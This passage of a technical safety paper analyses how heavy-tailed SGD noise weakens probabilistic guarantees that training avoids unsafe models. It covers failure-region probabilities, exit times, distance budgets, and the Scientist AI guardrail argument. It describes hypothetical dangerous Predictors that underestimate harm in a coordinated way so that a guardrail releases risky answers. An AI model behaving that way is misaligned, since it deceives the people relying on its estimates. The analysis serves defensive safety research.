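When a barrier separates a safe model from an unsafe one, heavy-tailed noise invalidates only some steps of a safety argument. We start with Oberman's theorem because we can redo its calculation with α-stable noise when the loss is quadratic.

### The long-run distribution under α-stable noise

Let one parameter with loss L = x²/2 follow

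dX = −X dt + dZ

where Z is a symmetric α-stable Lévy process. An α-stable variable Y has scale s if the average of cos(uY) is exp(−|su|^α) for every u. Here Z changes by a variable of scale 1 in each unit of model time. At α = 2, this is exactly the noise in Oberman's one-parameter example.

*Unbiased approximation of the ergodic measure for piecewise α-stable Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2024) shows that X settles into an α-stable distribution of scale α^(−1/α). At α = 2, this is the standard Gaussian, and the probability of the failure region (the interval from 4 to 6) is 0.003 per cent. At α = 1.5, the scale is 0.76 and the probability is 0.93 per cent, about 300 times as high. This comparison depends somewhat on the choice of scale, because the variance is infinite when α is below 2 and so can't be used to match the two distributions. At α = 1.5 with a scale of 1, the probability is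 1.5 per cent.

With heavy tails, the probability of being in the failure region falls only polynomially as the energy gap grows. For large R, the probability that X exceeds R falls as R^(−α). A failure region that starts at R has an energy gap of R²/2, so the probability falls as the gap to the power −α/2. Moving the edge of the region from 4 to 40 raises the gap from 8 to 800. With α = 1.5, the probability drops from 1.9 to 0.05 per cent. Under the Gaussian, it drops from 3 in 100,000 to less than 10⁻³⁴⁹.

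Making the loss steeper helps little more. *Cutoff ergodicity bounds in Wasserstein distance for a viscous energy shell model* (2023) gives the long-run distribution for any curvature h and noise scale ε, and its tail is proportional to

ε^α / (αhR^α)

Jumps carry the parameter beyond R at a rate proportional to (ε/R)^α, regardless of the loss. The gradient then brings it back in a time of order 1/h, so doubling the curvature h halves the length of each visit but does not make visits less frequent. In the α-stable model of SGD, halving the learning rate divides the long-run probability of being beyond R by only 2^(α−1), or about 1.4 when α is 1.5.

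| One-parameter example | Gaussian noise | α-stable noise, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run probability of the failure region | 0.003% | 0.93% |
| Average time to get from the minimum to x = 4 or beyond | about 2,000 units | about 40 units, counting single jumps only |
| Probability of being in the region at t = log 2, starting from x = 10 | 75% | 74% |
| Guaranteed decay of the chi-squared divergence | exp(−2t) | exp(−1.5t) |
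| Highest ratio to the long-run density at t = 5, starting from x = 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.1 |

When a jump overshoots the failure region, the parameter usually still passes through the region on its way back. The gradient causes that crossing, so the third row hardly changes.

### Relaxation and the ceiling

Oberman's proof of exponential relaxation relies on continuous paths, but the conclusion still holds for a quadratic loss under α-stable noise. *Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (Gentil and Imbert, 2008) proves that the chi-squared divergence from the long-run distribution then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt) when the curvature is 1. The proof replaces the squared slope of the density ratio with squared differences in that ratio between points that a jump can connect. Some jump directions can be more common than others, provided opposite directions are equally common and jumps are not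 confined to a few exact directions.

The last step of Oberman's proof, which turns a small divergence into a bound on one region, works for any pair of distributions. Combining it with the result of Gentil and Imbert gives

P(Xₜ ∈ F) ≤ G_α(F) + √(χ₀² G_α(F)) · exp(−αt/2)

where G_α is the new long-run distribution and χ₀² the initial divergence from it. If χ₀² is 1, the burn-in in the example takes about 3.1 units of model time, compared with 5.2 under Gaussian noise. Training reaches its guarantee sooner, but only because the guarantee is so much weaker.

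The bound still depends on the starting distribution and is useless if χ₀² is infinite. *Asymptotic behaviour for the Fractional Heat Equation in the Euclidean space* (2017) notes that no single rate holds for all starting distributions without a condition like finite χ₀². Relatedly, *Lyapunov-type Conditions for Non-strong Ergodicity of Markov Processes* (2019) proves that no fixed burn-in is long enough for every starting point. This restriction is mild, since starting ten times farther away adds only about 2.3 units to the burn-in.

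For other strongly convex losses, a simpler argument works with almost any noise. It compares two copies of training that receive the same noise, one started from the actual starting point and one from the long-run distribution. The noise cancels in their difference, and the gradient shrinks the distance between them at least as fast as exp(−mt), where m is the smallest curvature. *Refined basic couplings and Wasserstein-type distances for SDEs with Lévy noises* (2016) confirms that this gives exponential convergence without special conditions on the jumps.

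Two nearby copies can still lie on opposite sides of the edge of F, so the bound needs a margin. Let F_δ be F enlarged by a distance δ, and let D be the average initial distance between the copies, which is finite if α is above 1 and the start has a finite mean. Then

P(Xₜ ∈ F) ≤ G_α(F_δ) + (D/δ) · exp(−mt)

Relaxation therefore still occurs in any single convex basin. *Coupling and exponential ergodicity for stochastic differential equations driven by Lévy processes* (2015) extends exponential convergence to losses that are convex only outside some ball, given suitable noise. Such a loss can have several basins, and jumps should speed up relaxation between them. But with jumps, training approaches a distribution that no longer gives exponentially more weight to lower losses.

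The ceiling M · G(F) also holds when G_α replaces G, because its proof requires only that the dynamics leave the long-run distribution unchanged. Heavy tails can make the ceiling more useful. After a start at x = 10 under Gaussian noise, the maximum ratio of the density to its long-run value never falls below e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, because of points far out in the tail. Under α-stable noise with α = 1.5, the maximum falls to about 1.1 within five units of time. From then on, the probability of the failure region is at most about 10 per cent above its long-run value. However, that long-run value is nearly 1 per cent, which may already be too high.

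A developer could also change the algorithm so that it still targets the Gibbs measure. Sahin and colleagues propose a method that computes four independent gradient estimates, takes a central point among three of them, and clips the difference between that point and the fourth. It averages several such estimates and adds Gaussian noise. They prove that the distribution of the parameters, averaged over training, approaches the Gibbs measure even if the gradient noise has infinite variance.

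Their measure of closeness, relative Fisher information, can be small even when the distribution gives the wrong weights to well-separated basins. In a single convex basin, it controls the probability of every region, but with an added error, so certifying a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would require a Fisher information of around 10⁻⁶⁰. Their bound on the number of steps grows as the inverse square of that value, so it would be around 10¹²⁰.

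### Jump directions in high dimensions

Oberman's volume-spreading bound becomes stronger with each added parameter, but whether this makes heavy tails less important in large networks depends on the direction of the jumps.

Suppose that the noise is equally strong in all directions and the loss has the same curvature everywhere. The long-run distribution is then a Gaussian vector multiplied by an independent, heavy-tailed random factor. This factor spreads out the distance from the minimum, so the parameters no longer concentrate on a thin shell, and being within half the typical distance of the minimum is no longer exponentially unlikely in high dimensions. The direction from the minimum is still uniform, however, so regions that cover few directions still have low probability. With 1,000 parameters, a cone that extends 60 degrees from its axis covers less than 10⁻⁶² of all directions.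 The long-run probability of being in the cone and the probability that a single jump from the minimum lands in it are therefore both below 10⁻⁶², however heavy the tail.

A flat edge does not have this protection, because the component of the noise perpendicular to the edge has the same tail index α as the whole vector. The exit time therefore remains polynomial regardless of the number of dimensions.

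Now suppose each parameter has independent α-stable noise, as in the 2019 model by Şimşekli and colleagues. A very large noise vector then nearly always gets its length from one parameter, so it points along one of the 2,000 directions parallel to a coordinate axis. If the cone is centred on one of those directions, about one in 2,000 large jumps falls inside it. The risk still falls as the number of dimensions d grows, but only in proportion to 1/d.

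Real gradient noise probably has a limited set of large-jump directions too. With power-law noise, an extreme minibatch gradient usually comes from one extreme example, and that example sets the direction of the SGD step. If large jumps lay in a 20-dimensional subspace containing the cone's axis, about 1 per cent of them would point into the cone. The anisotropy that Zhang, Yang and Tu measured is consistent with a limited set of directions, although they did not look at the rare large values.

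A developer can examine the likely directions of large jumps more easily than the tail itself. The examples with the largest gradients near the minimum show these directions, and the developer can move a copy of the model along each one and test its behaviour. This check is more complete for a fixed fine-tuning dataset than during pretraining, when the most extreme examples may not have appeared yet.

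### The Scientist AI Predictor argument

Bengio and colleagues make an argument that does not depend on a loss barrier. Their Scientist AI Predictor would assign probabilities to statements, including statements about the harm that releasing its own answers could do. A guardrail would use those estimates to withhold risky answers. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail still raises the log-odds of a designated harm by more than a chosen threshold.

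The argument sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands of equal loss and involves two numbers:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when training starts.
- **C_bad** is a cap on enrichment. At no step may training raise the dangerous fraction of any band to more than C_bad times its initial value.

The dangerous fraction of every band is then at most C_bad · R_shell throughout training. Averaging over the bands gives

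P(the Predictor is dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

This proof does not use a noise distribution, a continuous path or an exit time, so heavy tails cannot invalidate it. It also does not require an energy gap between safe and dangerous Predictors, since it compares only Predictors with similar losses. Like Oberman's theorem, it bounds the probability at one step, not over the whole run.

Bengio and colleagues assume the cap and give reasons to expect it to be small. The training objective never rewards a Predictor for what happens after deployment, so it does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions while staying accurate enough to keep its loss low. Training could favour such Predictors only if something that affects it, such as gradient size or curvature, happened to be correlated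 with danger.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small for geometric reasons. Suppose that Predictors in a band can deviate from the correct answers in 10,000 independent ways, and that 100 of these matter for the harm. If deviations point in uniformly random directions, the harmful ones account for 1 per cent of the squared deviation on average. Their bound puts the chance that they account for 10 per cent below 10⁻³¹³. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can fail if the harmful deviations lie along flat directions of the loss, which contain most of a band's volume.

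### How noise affects the enrichment cap

Gaussian Langevin dynamics partly supports the cap in the long run. The Gibbs density depends only on the loss, so within a band of width Δ it varies by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/σ²). If the initial density varies within the band by a factor of at most q, the long-run enrichment cannot exceed q · exp(2Δ/σ²). This bound is close to 1 when the band is narrow and the initial density is nearly uniform within it. But q can be enormous in high dimensions, and the calculation doesn't cover the early part of training.

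With heavy-tailed noise, the long-run density need not depend only on the loss, and this support can fail. Suppose the dangerous models are those inside the cone with 1,000 parameters, and the loss curvature and initial distribution are the same in all directions. The initial dangerous fraction is then below 10⁻⁶² in every band. If jumps are also equally likely in all directions, the fraction never changes and C_bad is 1. If instead each parameter has independent α-stable noise and the cone is centred on a coordinate axis, the long-run fraction approaches one in 2,000 in bands of very high loss, so C_bad must exceed 10⁵⁸. Training seldom visits those bands, but the cap must hold there too.

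A jump in one parameter would rarely produce the coordinated errors that concern Bengio and colleagues. A jump along the gradient of a training example is more worrying because it can change the answers to many related questions at once. Bengio and colleagues require the training data to give substantial weight to questions about harm. If a few of those questions produced the largest gradients, the rare jumps would directly change the estimates that the guardrail uses. This possibility is a reason to measure the enrichment, but it is not evidence that the enrichment is large, because the jumps could make the estimates either more or less cautious.

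Fine-tuning experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that many coordinated errors are hard to produce. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail that must misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error has a probability of 1 per cent and errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Their theorem does not rely on independence. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, however, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples changed a chat model's responses to hundreds of harmful requests together. Those examples gave the model a direct signal that the Predictor's training is meant to exclude, so the experiments are evidence about how easily errors coincide, but not about whether training would push the Predictor towards them.

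Nobody can currently compute R_shell or C_bad for a real system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands, and they accept that this could refute a claimed bound but not prove one. They also suggest that adding noise might dilute any accidental concentration of dangerous Predictors, though its effect on C_bad is unknown. When fine-tuning starts from a single checkpoint, the argument has no useful starting distribution because all the initial probability lies on one model.

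The same paper has a weaker result that doesn't depend on the cap. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the correct Bayesian answers, and the deployed system is safe if those answers make the guardrail adequate. This result requires training to converge. At a constant learning rate, heavy-tailed noise would keep pushing the parameters away from the minimum, so the learning rate would have to decay.

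### Exit probabilities for a finite run

A real training run has a fixed length, and a polynomial exit time may be long enough for it. Under both exit laws, the exit time is close to exponentially distributed. If the mean is τ steps, the chance of leaving the basin within T steps is about

1 − exp(−T/τ)

which is close to T/τ when the run is much shorter than τ. The table takes a basin of width r = 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and noise with P(|ξ| > x) = x^(−α) above 1, so that τ is about (r/η)^α.

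| Length of run | α = 3 (τ = 1 billion steps) | α = 1.5 (τ = 32,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1 in a million | 3% |
| 1 million steps | 1 in 1,000 | almost certain |

For the short run with α = 3, a polynomial exit time is enough for most purposes. Even if the estimate of τ were ten times too high, the risk would be only one in 100,000. The long run with α = 1.5 has no useful guarantee.

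Meeting a stricter safety target requires a much lower learning rate with heavy-tailed jumps than under the exponential Kramers law. To keep the risk of a million-step run below one in a million, τ must be at least 10¹² steps. Under the Kramers law with V = 0.2 and the factor A ignored, a learning rate of 0.007 is low enough. Jumps with α = 3 require a rate of 0.0001, and jumps with α = 1.5 require 10⁻⁸.

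Lowering the learning rate also means taking more steps to do the same amount of training. The expected number of exits by jumping in a fixed model time is proportional to η^(α−1). Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore reduces this number a hundredfold when α = 3, but only by a factor of 3.2 when α = 1.5. The long run in the table would need a learning rate ten million times lower to reduce its risk to 1 per cent.

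When the learning rate changes during the run, the total jump risk is the sum of the exit rates at each step. A linear decay to zero divides this risk by α + 1 compared with a constant learning rate, which removes three quarters of it when α is 3. These estimates apply only once training is near a minimum, and they cover exits caused by noise but not drift down a slope.

### Distance budgets

A limit on the total distance travelled covers drift, climbing and jumping together. If the longest possible update at step t is bₜ, then after T steps the parameters lie within

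b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T

of where they started. If this sum is smaller than the distance from the starting point to the nearest edge of the basin, exit is impossible, whatever the noise. For a run that starts at the minimum, that distance is r. The same argument works with the distance to the failure region itself, so it doesn't even require a barrier in the loss.

SGD with a clipping threshold of c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001 moves the parameters by at most 0.00001 per step, or 0.01 in 1,000 steps. With momentum, if each update adds nine tenths of the previous one, the limit can rise to 0.1. Weight decay must be counted separately, because it shrinks the parameters regardless of the clipped gradient. For a model with seven billion parameters of typical size 0.02, a weight decay of 0.1 could add up to about 1.7 of movement over the same 1,000 steps.

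Adam's budget is far larger. If each of the seven billion parameters moves by 0.00001, one step has a length of about 0.8, so 1,000 steps allow a distance of about 840. The strict limit is higher, since with β₂ = 0.999 a coordinate can move by up to 7.3 times the learning rate in one step. A real run moves a much shorter distance because its steps partly cancel, but the budget must cover the case where they all point the same way.

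Adam's budget looks more reasonable when measured one parameter at a time. Even at the strict limit, no parameter can change by more than 0.073 in those 1,000 steps, so Adam cannot leave the basin in that time if r∞, the per-parameter measure of basin width, is larger than 0.073.

Proving a useful distance is the main difficulty. The noise-averaged guarantee by Chen and colleagues covers a distance of only about 0.004. Clipped SGD with the settings above, without momentum or weight decay, would use up that distance in 400 steps. A developer could enforce the limit directly by moving the parameters back to the surface of a ball around the starting point whenever an update takes them outside it. The optimiser and the length of the run would then not matter, but a ball of radius 0.004 might leave the model too little room to learn the new task.
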